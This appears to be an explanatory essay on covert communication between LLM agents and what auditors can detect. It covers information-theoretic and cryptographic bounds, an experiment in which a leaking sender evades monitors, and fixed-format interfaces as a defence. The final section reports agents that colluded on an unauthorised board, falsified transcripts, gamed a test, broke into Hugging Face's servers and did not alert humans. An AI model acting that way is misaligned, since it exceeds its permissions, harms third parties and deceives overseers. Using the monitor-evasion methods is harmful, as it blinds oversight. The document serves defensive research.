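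Even a slow channel can eventually carry a large secret. Mestel showed that in deterministic systems with a finite number of states, total leakage grows either in proportion to time or only with its logarithm, and he gave an efficient method for telling which. Logarithmic growth is much safer, since each additional bit takes longer to leak than the one before. His method could help with a simple scheduler or a fixed protocol, but it doesn't cover an LLM agent that generates its replies at random. Mestel left the problem open for systems with randomness.

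### Whether greater capability favours the agents

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as agents improve. The planning, coordination and programming skills that companies want in agents would also help them build hidden channels and choose what to send. He argues that agents can counter each advantage of better overseers, which would interpret messages more accurately, test agents more effectively and find more channels. Agents can obscure what they write, authenticate each other so that an overseer can't pose as an accomplice, and use the remaining capacity to send the most harmful fact.

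This claim rests on argument alone, since the note reports no experiment in which both sides become more capable. The argument is most convincing for a passive auditor, because greater skill doesn't help once agents can make transcripts with a hidden exchange indistinguishable from those without one.

The argument is weaker when the defender can change the system. In Schroeder de Witt's version of the billing example, the customer lacks the skill or the resources to check the exact amount. A more capable customer could calculate the correct bill and refuse any other, leaving the service no choice of amount. Schroeder de Witt points out that outsiders generally can't reproduce a trained agent's choices in this way. This is a serious problem in an open negotiation, where no formula gives the correct price, but not for a bill based on published prices. How much the defender gains from greater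 capability therefore depends on how much of the agents' task someone else can calculate.

Schroeder de Witt's review of the evidence also gives defenders more reason for hope than his main argument does. He concludes that monitoring can substantially improve security, although agents may adapt to it. He notes that none of the hiding schemes he reviews offers principled guarantees against a monitor that deliberately changes messages. But simple paraphrasing can make the messages significantly less useful, and it may not remove information that depends on their meaning.

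The agents' ability to coordinate is uncertain too. In experiments, language models have often settled on the same obvious choice without communicating, which supports his assumption about shared knowledge. But preliminary work suggests that independent agents need shared materials, repeated contact or common knowledge to agree on a compatible way of hiding messages. An overseer could reduce repeated contact by starting each negotiation with a new agent that has no memory of earlier ones. Lampson also required confined programs to be memoryless, but a new LLM agent still has everything it learned in training.

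## The 2026 theorem on undetectable conversations

Starting each negotiation with a new agent stops two agents from reusing a secret they agreed on earlier, but they may not need one. In *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (April 2026), Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that two agents with no prior shared secret can hold a hidden conversation. A passive auditor can't distinguish the transcript from an honest one, even if the auditor knows the models, the protocol and both private contexts.

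### What the auditor has to work with

The theorem is strong because its auditor is so well informed. Few real auditors would have everything in the left-hand column.

| The auditor has | The auditor does not have |
|---|---|
| Every message, in order | The random choices each agent made in picking its words |
| Full descriptions of both models | The activations, which are the numbers inside a model while it computes its output |
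| The protocol | Any secret the agents establish during the conversation |
| Both private contexts | The power to change, delay or block messages |
| Any feasible amount of computing time | Unlimited computing time |

This auditor can generate unlimited honest transcripts for comparison. Real auditors often lack such a reference. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting examples of innocent reasoning by a language model requires already knowing which examples hide nothing. The theorem therefore applies even to an auditor who has solved this problem.

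The right-hand column shows where an auditor could look for more evidence. For example, an auditor with the agents' random choices could re-run each model and check whether it produces the same messages, but it would then be auditing more than the transcript.

### Why a better reader does not help

As before, let P be the distribution of honest transcripts and Q the distribution of transcripts with a hidden exchange. A test A reads a transcript x and outputs 1 if it raises a flag. Its advantage is the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate:

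Adv(A) = |Pr[A(x) = 1 when x comes from Q] − Pr[A(x) = 1 when x comes from P]|.

Under the standard definition, given in the University of Toronto's *Lecture 4* on cryptography, P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, a number such as the length of a key, which designers increase to get more protection. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. According to MIT's *computational secrecy* notes, a quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

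This is the total variation distance (TV) from the first section, with the auditor restricted to feasible tests. If no feasible test has an advantage above ε, the earlier limits apply with ε in place of TV. At even odds, the auditor is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε/2, and penalizing flagged transcripts deters almost nothing.

A detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + ε either. Suppose the auditor generates an honest transcript and uses the detector to score both it and the suspicious transcript. The auditor flags the suspicious transcript if it scores higher, and tosses a coin if the two tie. If the suspicious transcript is honest, the auditor flags it exactly half the time. If it contains a hidden exchange, the chance of a flag is the detector's AUROC. The difference between these two rates is the procedure's advantage, which is at most ε.

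The definition covers every efficient test, meaning any program with a feasible running time, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Such tests include word statistics, an LLM that looks for odd phrasing, and a panel of such LLMs. The definition also covers tests written by someone who knows exactly how the agents hide their messages, so the agents don't have to keep their method secret.

Processing the transcripts first does not help an auditor tell the two kinds apart. Suppose the auditor summarises every negotiation and gives the summaries to an AI reader. If the reader could distinguish the two kinds of summary, the summariser and the reader together would be a feasible test of the original transcripts, which the definition rules out. The Toronto notes call this property closure under efficient operations.

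The same reasoning applies to an AI reader far more capable than today's. To prove such results, cryptographers show that anyone with a successful test could use it to solve a mathematical problem they believe is infeasible. A more capable AI might solve that problem, but it would have to make a mathematical discovery, however skilled it was at interpreting negotiations.

Reading more transcripts does little to help the auditor. If the auditor's advantage on one conversation is at most ε, the advantage across k independent conversations is at most kε. If ε were 2^(−128), a billion conversations would raise the advantage to no more than about 3 × 10^(−30). But a real system has a fixed key length, and its programmers can make mistakes, so the auditor's actual advantage could be much larger than the theoretical bound.

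### Cachin's bound on every test

An older definition sets a higher standard, because it also applies to auditors with unlimited computing power. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, which he first presented in 1998, treats the detection of hidden messages as a statistical test between two explanations for the same text. Steganography is the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones. Cachin measures the difference between the explanations by their relative entropy:

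D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

This is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the hiding is perfect. Suppose that D(P‖Q) is at most r. If α is the auditor's false-alarm rate and β its miss rate, then every test satisfies

α log₂ (α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α)/β) ≤ r.

The left-hand side is the relative entropy left after the auditor sorts transcripts into "flag" and "no flag". Sorting can't increase relative entropy. If the auditor must never accuse an honest company, α is zero and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^(−r). At r = 0.1, the auditor misses at least 93% of hidden exchanges, however much computing power it has.

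Small differences add up over independent messages. For 100 messages with r = 0.1 each, the total is 10, and the lower limit on the miss rate falls from 93% for one message to about 0.1% for all 100. Cachin notes that the best test's actual miss rate also falls at roughly this exponential rate over a long series. Agents that exchange many messages therefore run a growing risk of detection unless the hiding is perfect.

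Vadhan and Rosen (2006) explain in *Private-Key Encryption* that encryption can resist every possible test only if there are almost as many possible keys as possible messages, so a 1,000-bit message needs a key of about 1,000 bits. Two agents that have never met have no such key, so Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's result for them covers only feasible tests. An auditor with unlimited computing time, which no real auditor has, might still find a difference.

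Cachin also warned that the usefulness of the definition depends on how accurately ordinary messages are modeled. Text that looks like random bits would be perfectly hidden among other random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For LLM agents, the model description describes ordinary messages exactly, so the auditor avoids this problem, but the agents also know exactly what to imitate.

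### What happens if a condition fails

The theorem requires some unpredictability, which Vaikuntanathan and Zamir measure by min-entropy. The min-entropy of a message is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely form. In the first section's examples, four equally likely acceptances have a min-entropy of 2 bits, the same as their entropy, while the agent that writes "Agreed" 97% of the time has a min-entropy of only 0.04 bits. Earlier results required the min-entropy of each message to grow with the security parameter, which is impossible if the messages are short. The new theorem requires only enough messages with min-entropy above some fixed level, so the messages can be short and can have routine ones in between.

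If every message were fully predictable, any departure would stand out. A negotiation with only a few rounds may also contain too few unpredictable messages for two agents to communicate secretly if they haven't already agreed on a key. Agents that already share a secret key for that conversation need fewer. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that such agents can use essentially all the entropy in the honest messages. The first section's hundred acceptances, with 2 bits of entropy each, could then carry close to the maximum of 200 hidden bits. The auditor therefore can't treat a short conversation as safe without knowing that the agents had no earlier opportunity to agree on a key.

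Both agents also have to take part in a hidden conversation. If the seller's agent is honest, it will neither look for a hidden message nor answer one. The buyer's agent could still send information one way to somebody else who sees the messages, such as an intruder on the seller's computers. A company that could be sure of its own agent would not have to worry about the other one recruiting it, but it would have to examine the agent to be sure, since the transcript can't show whether the agent is honest. The company's own good intentions are not enough, because an outsider could take over its agent by tampering with the software that runs it or by planting instructions in text that it reads, as Pandey and colleagues mention.

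The theorem also assumes that the auditor never intervenes. If a mediator rewords or delays messages, the receiver no longer gets exactly what the sender chose, and the proof doesn't apply. The hidden conversation may still work, because some hidden messages survive alteration. Whether it does depends on what the mediator changes and how much freedom the agents have left. An auditor who intervenes could also impersonate one of the agents, unless the agents can authenticate each other.

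The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any feasible time. Most modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. If one of them turned out to be false, the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold, and a feasible test might exist. The auditor could then apply it to old transcripts, which is a reason to keep them. The test might still miss agents that had shared a long enough secret in advance, because Cachin showed that such parties can sometimes hide messages perfectly without any assumption about hard problems.

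### A possibility is not an accusation

An auditor's inability to rule out a hidden conversation is not evidence that one took place. Suppose the auditor believes before the audit that one conversation in 1,000 contains a hidden exchange of the kind in the theorem. After a clean audit, the probability is still about one in 1,000, because honest and dishonest transcripts pass at almost the same rate. The excellent detector in the first section cut the risk to about one in 10,000 only because those hidden exchanges left detectable traces.

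The figure also stays at one in 1,000 after a flag. The theorem proves only that suitable programs can exist, so using it to argue that two companies' agents are probably colluding is a mistake, the opposite of the one an auditor makes by certifying a clean transcript. Suspecting particular agents of running such a program requires other evidence, such as a motive, a tampered system or a suspicious result.

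Auditors can also find things whose absence they can't certify. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies this difference in the related problem of whether any prompt makes a language model reveal a protected secret. An auditor can quickly verify that a given prompt reveals the secret, but deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Certifying that none exists is at least as hard.

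They also planted secrets in models and recorded the response to every one of 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 combinations of a secret and a model, at least one prompt caused a leak. An audit of 256 randomly chosen prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of these combinations. If only one prompt causes a leak, such an audit misses it about 94% of the time, because it covers one-sixteenth of the prompts.

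Feng and Stiller's auditor could fix this by testing all 4,096 prompts. The auditor in the theorem has already read the whole transcript, so it has nothing left to sample. More thorough auditing helps when the auditor hasn't yet examined the material that contains the evidence, but not when no feasible test can recognise that evidence.

### Careless agents

Real agents will make mistakes that the theorem's agents don't make, and auditors will catch them, which is a good reason to keep auditing. In an experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a monitor that knew a sender's method of choosing messages could barely detect its use from one message but did so reliably from 16. They also cite the square-root law of steganography. Under this law, when hiding is imperfect, the amount of information a sender can hide at a given risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of messages, so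 a hundred times as many messages allow only ten times as much hidden information.

Hiding messages well is also difficult. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir found that simpler versions of the cryptographic tool they needed were either impossible or open to efficient attacks. Anwar and colleagues report that language models can reason in simple codes when instructed to, but do worse on more complex texts. Much of that evidence comes from models of 2025 or earlier and concerns what a model can do by itself. An agent that can run code could leave the difficult part to a program.

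The objection fails if an auditor treats success at catching careless agents as evidence that the rest are honest. In the first section's example, ten of 10,000 conversations contained a hidden exchange, and the detector caught 90% of those. If four of the ten are of the kind in the theorem, the detector finds five or six exchanges, nearly all of them among the careless six, and flags the other four no more often than honest conversations. An auditor that tested the detector only on careless examples would still believe that it catches 90% of hidden exchanges. Improving the detector until it caught every careless exchange would not help it find the other four.

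For the same reason, if the number of flags falls, the auditor can't tell from the transcripts whether the agents have stopped hiding things or become better at it.

### Effects outside the conversation

Another objection is that agents hide messages for a purpose, and the purpose may be visible even if the messages aren't. Anwar and colleagues test for this by comparing the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know how to read the hidden content. Both do the same task with and without the message. The "steganographic gap" is how much more the message helps the receiver than it helps the sentinel.

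Suppose the task is to guess whether a buyer expects high or low demand. Without the buyer's messages, the receiver and the sentinel are each right 50% of the time. With them, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The receiver gains 30 percentage points and the sentinel 5, so the gap is 25 points, or 83% of the receiver's gain. According to Anwar and colleagues, this approach can detect hidden messages even when the hiding is perfect by Cachin's definition.

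This is consistent with the theorem because the receiver acts on both the transcript and a secret that the auditor lacks. The receiver's actions can therefore reveal a difference that no feasible test could find in the transcript.

But the test requires much more than a log. The auditor must know the correct answers, have a suitable sentinel and be able to observe the receiver with and without the message. The auditor must also choose the right task, because a test about demand may show no gap if the hidden message was about tomorrow's price. A receiver that recognises the test could also give wrong answers on purpose.

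*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among LLM agents, also examines both actions and messages. It measures "regret", or how far the group's result falls short of the best possible under full cooperation. If the best possible score is 100 and the agents reach 88, their regret is 12. This works when agents are supposed to share a goal and the auditor can calculate the best result. There may be no such benchmark for a buyer and a seller, because their goals partly conflict. A poor result can also come from ordinary mistakes.

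Schroeder de Witt adds that detecting effects helps only if they become visible in time to prevent harm. If two suppliers' agents fix prices for a year, the auditor can compare many sales with costs and with other markets, and intervene before the year is over. If a clinic's agent reveals one employee's diagnosis, the only visible effect may be a missed promotion several months later, which could have many innocent explanations.

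## An incident-routing test of what a passive audit can certify

The theorem's auditor knows both agents' private contexts. Real auditors often don't, because showing them the private records would disclose the data that the audit should protect. Pandey and colleagues studied an auditor who knows exactly how often each message occurs but not which private record lies behind it. They proved that such an audit usually leaves open a range of possible leakage. They also tested a small language model that routed incident reports and showed that restricting the messages can achieve what auditing them could not.

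### An auditor who cannot see the records

The motivating example is a personal assistant that runs on a user's device and can read emails, documents and health records. It delegates a routine task to a cloud agent, which doesn't need most of this information. The auditor reads every message that leaves the device and can also watch what the cloud agent does.

Pandey and colleagues made this auditor unusually well informed. It knows how common each kind of private record is, how an honest assistant would respond to each one, how the cloud agent reacts to each message, and which attacks to suspect. It also knows the exact probability of every message, as if it had read infinitely many, so if it fails, the cause can't be a small sample.

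The auditor lacks a trustworthy link between each message and the record behind it. Network logs don't contain that link, and a compromised assistant could lie about it. The auditor also has no trusted way to feed test records to the assistant and see how it responds.

The theorem's auditor has this link but is limited to a feasible amount of computing time, and the agents use cryptography to evade the auditor. Pandey and colleagues' auditor would fail even with unlimited computing time, and even if the sender used no cryptography and shared no secret with the receiver.

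### Measuring leakage

Pandey and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, the average amount by which reading a message reduces uncertainty about the private record. If S is the record and Z the message, the mutual information is

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

H(S) is the entropy of the record before anyone reads the message, and H(S | Z) is the average entropy that remains after they read it. The mutual information is zero if the message has nothing to do with the record, and equals H(S) if the message always identifies the record.

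The same quantity can be written as

I(S; Z) = H(S) + H(Z) − H(S, Z),

where H(S, Z) is the entropy of the record and the message taken together. The auditor can calculate the first two terms, but the third depends on which messages go with which records. Similarly, someone might know how many people in a town are rich and how many voted for each party, but not how the rich voted.

Suppose the record is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the assistant writes "Received" two-thirds of the time and "Confirmed" one-third of the time. The table gives the probability of each combination of bit and word for two possible senders.

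| Private bit | Honest sender: "Received" | Honest sender: "Confirmed" | Leaking sender: "Received" | Leaking sender: "Confirmed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The auditor sees only the totals, which are the same for both senders. The honest sender leaks nothing. With the leaking sender, "Confirmed" proves the bit is 1, while "Received" means it is 0 with probability 3/4. On average this reveals 0.459 bits.

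### The range of possible leakage

A sender with these totals can leak any amount from zero to 0.459 bits per message. Pandey and colleagues proved that, in general, the leakage compatible with an audit can be anything from zero to a maximum that depends on how common each record and each message is. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value.

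Reading more messages doesn't narrow the range, since the auditor already knows their distribution exactly. Watching the receiver doesn't narrow it either, as long as the receiver's behaviour depends only on the messages it gets.

The auditor also has to consider the whole transcript, because adding up the limits for individual messages can underestimate how much a conversation could leak. In the example above, the limit for one message is 0.459 bits, but two messages about two independent private bits could leak up to 1.099 bits, which is more than twice that limit (0.918). If the sender knew both private bits before writing the first message, the maximum would be 1.394 bits.

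For one message, the range shrinks to a single value only if there is just one possible record, so there is no secret to protect, or just one possible message, so the assistant can't communicate anything.

A better-informed auditor might know the part of each record that the task requires, such as the team that should handle an incident. The messages must reveal that part, so the lower end of the range is no longer zero. The upper end adds the most that the messages could reveal about the rest of the record. Pandey and colleagues showed that this range shrinks to a single value only if, for each team, the message or the rest of the record is fixed. A company can't usually control what is in its records, but it can require a fixed message for each team.

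### Sixteen routes and one private bit

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the problem with an abstract example. Each record contains a route, which is the team that should handle the incident, and a private bit. The 16 possible routes are equally likely, and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the route, so the record's entropy is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Each message contains the correct route and one extra bit that the task doesn't need.

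The honest sender sets the extra bit by tossing a fair coin, while the leaking sender makes it equal to the private bit.

| | Honest sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 32 possible messages | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Incidents with the correct route | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertainty about the record after the message | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Leakage, I(S; Z) | 4 bits | 5 bits |

Four bits of leakage are necessary because they are the route. The fifth could be a diagnosis, and the clinic example showed that a single bit can do serious harm. But the auditor sees the same statistics in both cases, even if it is given the true route of every incident.

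The receiver's behaviour doesn't reveal the difference either. If the receiver acts on the extra bit, it does so half the time with either sender. Its actions match the private bit only when the sender is leaking, but an auditor has to know the private bit to notice this. The test for hidden effects in the previous section also required an auditor who knew the correct answers.

### What the private bit would tell the auditor

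Now suppose the auditor learns the true private bit behind one message. There are four possible combinations of private bit and extra bit. With the honest sender, each has probability 1/4. With the leaking sender, the two combinations in which the bits match have probability 1/2 each, and the other two never occur. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore

½ (¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = ½.

At even odds, the best test is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2 = 3/4. The auditor accuses the sender if the two bits match. This catches the leaking sender every time but also accuses the honest sender half the time, so its average accuracy is 75%.

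Checking more messages now makes the auditor much more accurate. If it checks ten messages about ten different records and accuses the sender only when all ten match, it wrongly accuses the honest sender once in 1,024 times. If the sender is as likely to be honest as not, the auditor is right about 99.95% of the time.

This shows how valuable the private records are to an auditor, but also why owners may not want to hand them over. A company could give the auditor the records behind a random sample of messages, as long as the link between each record and its message comes from a source the agent can't tamper with.

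Pandey and colleagues point out that even this audit can miss a leak. If the sender and receiver share a fresh secret bit for each message, the leak can leave the relationship between records and messages unchanged for anyone without the secret. The theorem's auditor has the same problem.

### The experiment

To see how this works with real text, Pandey and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, to route made-up incident reports. They wrote 64 records, four for each of 16 routes. Each route combined one of four fault types, such as a storage or network failure, with one of four severity levels. The four records for each route differed only in administrative details, such as which office and shift received the report. These details determined a private bit, which was 0 in two of the records and 1 in the other two.

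The model had to reply with the type of fault, the severity and a one-sentence summary, without mentioning the administrative details. A simple program then read the fault and severity from the reply and chose the route. If either was missing or invalid, the program rejected the message.

The main test had 8,192 rounds for each sender. One leaking sender let an outsider recover the private bit in every round and still sent 98.60% of its incidents to the correct route. The honest sender routed 98.90% correctly in its first run and 98.69% in its second. The leaking sender's routes were at least as close to those of the first honest run as the second honest run's were. A company that checked only whether its incidents reached the right teams would not have detected the leak.

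Pandey and colleagues then tested whether several monitors, programs that score messages for signs of leaking, could distinguish the leaking sender from the honest one. Three checked for generic signs: unusual format or length, unusual patterns of characters, and text that the model would be unlikely to write. Another used exact knowledge of how the first leaking sender worked. The researchers later added a second leaking sender, designed to keep the distribution of messages for each route the same, and ran the same monitors on it. The table gives the monitors' AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing.

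| What the monitor used | Messages per score | First leaking sender | Second leaking sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How unlikely the text was | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The first sender's method | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The first sender's method | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The code for reading the leak, and the true private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

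The generic monitors did no better than guessing. For example, the one that looked for unlikely text flagged about 14% of the honest sender's messages and about 14% of the leaking sender's. A company that relied on it would have had to investigate many alarms that gave no useful evidence of a leak.

Knowing the method helped, especially with 16 messages. On single messages, the informed monitor was already close to the best possible score. Pandey and colleagues estimated a TV of 0.189 between honest and leaking messages, so by the formula in the first section no monitor could exceed

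0.5 + 0.189 − 0.189²/2 ≈ 0.671.

The monitor's score of 0.972 over 16 messages is high, but at the threshold Pandey and colleagues had set beforehand, it flagged only 36 of 64 groups of leaking messages. It also flagged one of 64 honest groups. The messages in each group came from separate incidents, so the result may not apply to a conversation in which each reply depends on the previous ones.

Against the second leaking sender, the same monitor performed close to chance even with 16 messages, although an outsider could recover the private bit in 97.7% of rounds. Only the monitor that knew the true private bit still detected the leak. This matches the theory that a sender can escape the audit by keeping the auditor's statistics the same, however well the auditor understands the sender's method.

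### When the honest sender is discreet

Despite the instruction, 18.8% of the honest sender's messages mentioned at least one administrative detail, and Pandey and colleagues estimated that its messages revealed about 0.26 bits of information about the private bit. When they asked the model to include these details, the estimate rose to 0.74 bits. The instruction reduced leakage considerably but did not eliminate it.

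These accidental leaks helped the informed monitor. Pandey and colleagues proved that, in a balanced case like this one, the statistical difference between the first leaking sender's messages and honest ones is proportional to how strongly honest messages depend on the private bit. If that dependence were half as strong, a monitor would need roughly four times as many messages to detect the leak. If honest messages revealed nothing about the bit, no monitor could detect this sender from its messages and routes.

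A company that relies on passive auditing therefore faces a trade-off. Training its agent to be more discreet protects privacy when the agent is honest, but makes an attacker who takes control of the agent harder to detect. Discretion is still worth having, because even an honest agent leaks information without it, but the company needs some other protection against a dishonest agent.

### How far the test can be generalised

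The test involved one small model, one task and 64 invented records, so we can't infer from its detection scores how monitors would perform on business negotiations or with today's much more capable models. The test was also unrealistically easy for the informed monitor, which could calculate how likely each message was under each of the 64 possible records. A real auditor couldn't list every private record that a personal assistant might hold.

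The proofs don't depend on the model or the size of the test. The experiment adds evidence that an ordinary language model leaves enough freedom for the problem to occur in practice, even in a three-line message about a simple task.

### Passing on only the route

The remedy is a canonical interface, the kind of fixed message format introduced earlier with Lampson's bill. In the experiment, a trusted program read the fault and severity from each message and replaced the whole message with one standard text for that route. If it couldn't find a valid route, it sent "REJECT" instead. The program didn't need access to the private record or information about which secret to protect.

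The receiver's decisions stayed the same because it had only used the fault and severity. Pandey and colleagues confirmed this in all 57,344 cases they checked, including those where the route was wrong. But an outsider could now recover the private bit from the first leaking sender only 49.95% of the time, instead of every time.

There are only 17 possible outputs, so a message can carry at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, which is still enough to leak a private bit. The protection comes from requiring the correct route. A sender that gives it has no choice about what the receiver sees, so it can leak something else only by giving the wrong route.

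Pandey and colleagues turned this into a precise limit. Let B be the private bit, R the true route, C the output of the interface, and ε the probability that C is not the correct output for R. If B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, the output can reveal at most 2ε bits about B beyond what the route reveals. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to bound how well an observer who knows both C and R can guess B. If C were always correct, it would give no information about B beyond R, and the observer would guess correctly half the time. Using the actual C instead can change the guess only when the route is wrong, which happens with probability ε. The observer therefore guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε and errs with probability at least 1/2 − ε.

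The second step converts errors into bits. If the best guess after a particular output is wrong with probability q, the remaining entropy is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

This is at least 2q whenever q is between 0 and 1/2, because the curve bends downwards and meets the straight line 2q at both ends. On average, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at least twice the chance of error:

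H(B | C, R) ≥ 2(1/2 − ε) = 1 − 2ε.

B had one bit of entropy before the observer saw the output, so

I(B; C | R) = 1 − H(B | C, R) ≤ 2ε.

The first leaking sender gave the wrong route or no valid route in 115 of 8,192 rounds, an error rate of 1.40%. The sender therefore leaked at most 0.028 bits per message, and nobody could have guessed the private bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time. Allowing for chance variation in the error rate raises the limit on leakage to 0.033 bits per message.

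This limit, unlike the monitors' scores, applies to every possible sender with the same error rate, even one that shares a secret key with the receiver. The key doesn't help because the correct output depends on neither the key nor the private bit.

### Errors, repeated messages and uneven secrets

Because of this limit, the company can also count how many incidents reach the wrong team instead of looking for hidden meanings in innocent text. A sender that tries to leak more must make more mistakes, and the teams will probably complain. However, the error rate can't show whether a particular mistake was deliberate, because the honest sender also made mistakes in 1.10% of rounds.

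The limit is weaker when many messages concern the same secret. Over n messages about one person, the chance of at least one wrong route is no more than nε. By the same argument, the total leakage is at most 2nε, provided that the routes carry no information about the secret. At an error rate of 1.40%, this limit exceeds one bit after 36 messages and no longer guarantees anything. A company could extend the protection by reducing errors or limiting how many messages an agent sends about each person.

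Secrets can also be unbalanced. If people with a certain diagnosis usually go to one clinic, the clinic's name reveals something about the diagnosis, and no interface that passes on the name can prevent this. The interface still limits what the messages reveal beyond the route. For unbalanced secrets, Pandey and colleagues' more general formula gives a limit of 0.163 bits per message at the same error rate.

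All of these limits concern the content of messages, so the company would have to control their timing separately.

### When the receiver needs more than a route

The interface discarded the one-sentence summary of each incident. This did no harm in the experiment, because the receiver never read the summary, but an engineer might have found it useful. Pandey and colleagues state that their remedy does not cover receivers who need free text.

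A fixed format also can't remove choices about content, such as the price of the broken bike. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) shows that a free choice among M equally good answers can carry at least log₂ M bits. In Tailor's experiments, hidden information was easier to recover in planning and negotiation tasks than in tightly constrained ones.

There are intermediate options between a fixed list of routes and free text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from three options at most 1.58 bits, while free text has no fixed limit. A company could let its agent send the first two kinds of answer after reading confidential files, but block free text. This would protect large files, though a single yes-or-no answer could still reveal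 a one-bit secret.

Another approach is to allow free text and count how much it could leak. *L3M* (2026), a design for running AI agents, counts each outgoing message's full encoded length against an allowance, because a message can't carry more information than its encoded length. This upper bound is safe but very loose. At eight bits per character, even "Thanks" counts as 48 bits. Compressing messages before measuring them reduces the count for routine phrases, but an original sentence still uses far more of the allowance than a short secret needs.

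*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this allowance useful answers require. In their system, a small model on the user's device holds the private data and a larger model in the cloud helps write the answer. The device tracks how far the private data shift each word away from what the system would otherwise have written. Once the shifts use up a set allowance, the private data can no longer influence the answer.

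They tested the system on school maths problems, hiding the numbers from the cloud model. With no limit on leakage, the smallest device model's accuracy rose from 41% alone to 83% with the cloud model's help. But the answers used an average of 75 to 104 bits of allowance, and with 23 bits or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without seeing the numbers. The allowance is an upper limit, so the answers may have revealed much less, but an allowance large enough for a useful answer was also large enough for many one-bit secrets.

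Yuan and colleagues also changed the task so that no private numbers had to leave the device. The cloud model wrote a program with placeholders, and the device filled in the numbers and ran it. This revealed nothing about the numbers and achieved 69% accuracy, compared with 92% when the cloud model saw the full problem. The approach works when only the user needs the answer, but a buyer's agent eventually has to send the seller an offer.

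## The OpenAI agents' message board and the review of their transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI had to reconstruct its agents' actions from transcripts that some of the agents had falsified, whereas the audits in the previous two sections all started from an accurate record. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

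This case was in some ways easy to audit. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so reviewers could read their private reasoning and actions as well as their messages. The messages were also in abbreviated English. The messages in the 2026 theorem, by contrast, look like ordinary work even to an auditor with a complete and accurate transcript.

### An attack to deceive an imaginary auditor

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198.

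*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised it could leave messages in a service the agents shared, and asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board and had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task.

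The agents could have submitted the string and passed, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive one. As part of this search, they entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

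More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reviewers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that actually alerted one.

In the first section, deterrence depended on how likely an audit is to catch misconduct. These agents expected an audit, so they tried to change what the auditor would see. An owner who tells agents that someone will check their transcripts may also need to protect the transcripts from the agents.

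### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The reviewers were two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay METR for the review but provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

On the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board during the incident and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The reviewers ended up with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning.

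No human team could have read all the transcripts in the time available, because many were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, the whole set contained 2.6 billion tokens, and one person reading 20,000 an hour would need about 65 years of full-time work to finish it. The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked selected passages themselves. The computing cost about $300 per transcript. A shorter transcript, such as one of a purchase negotiation with three rounds of offers, would cost far less to read.

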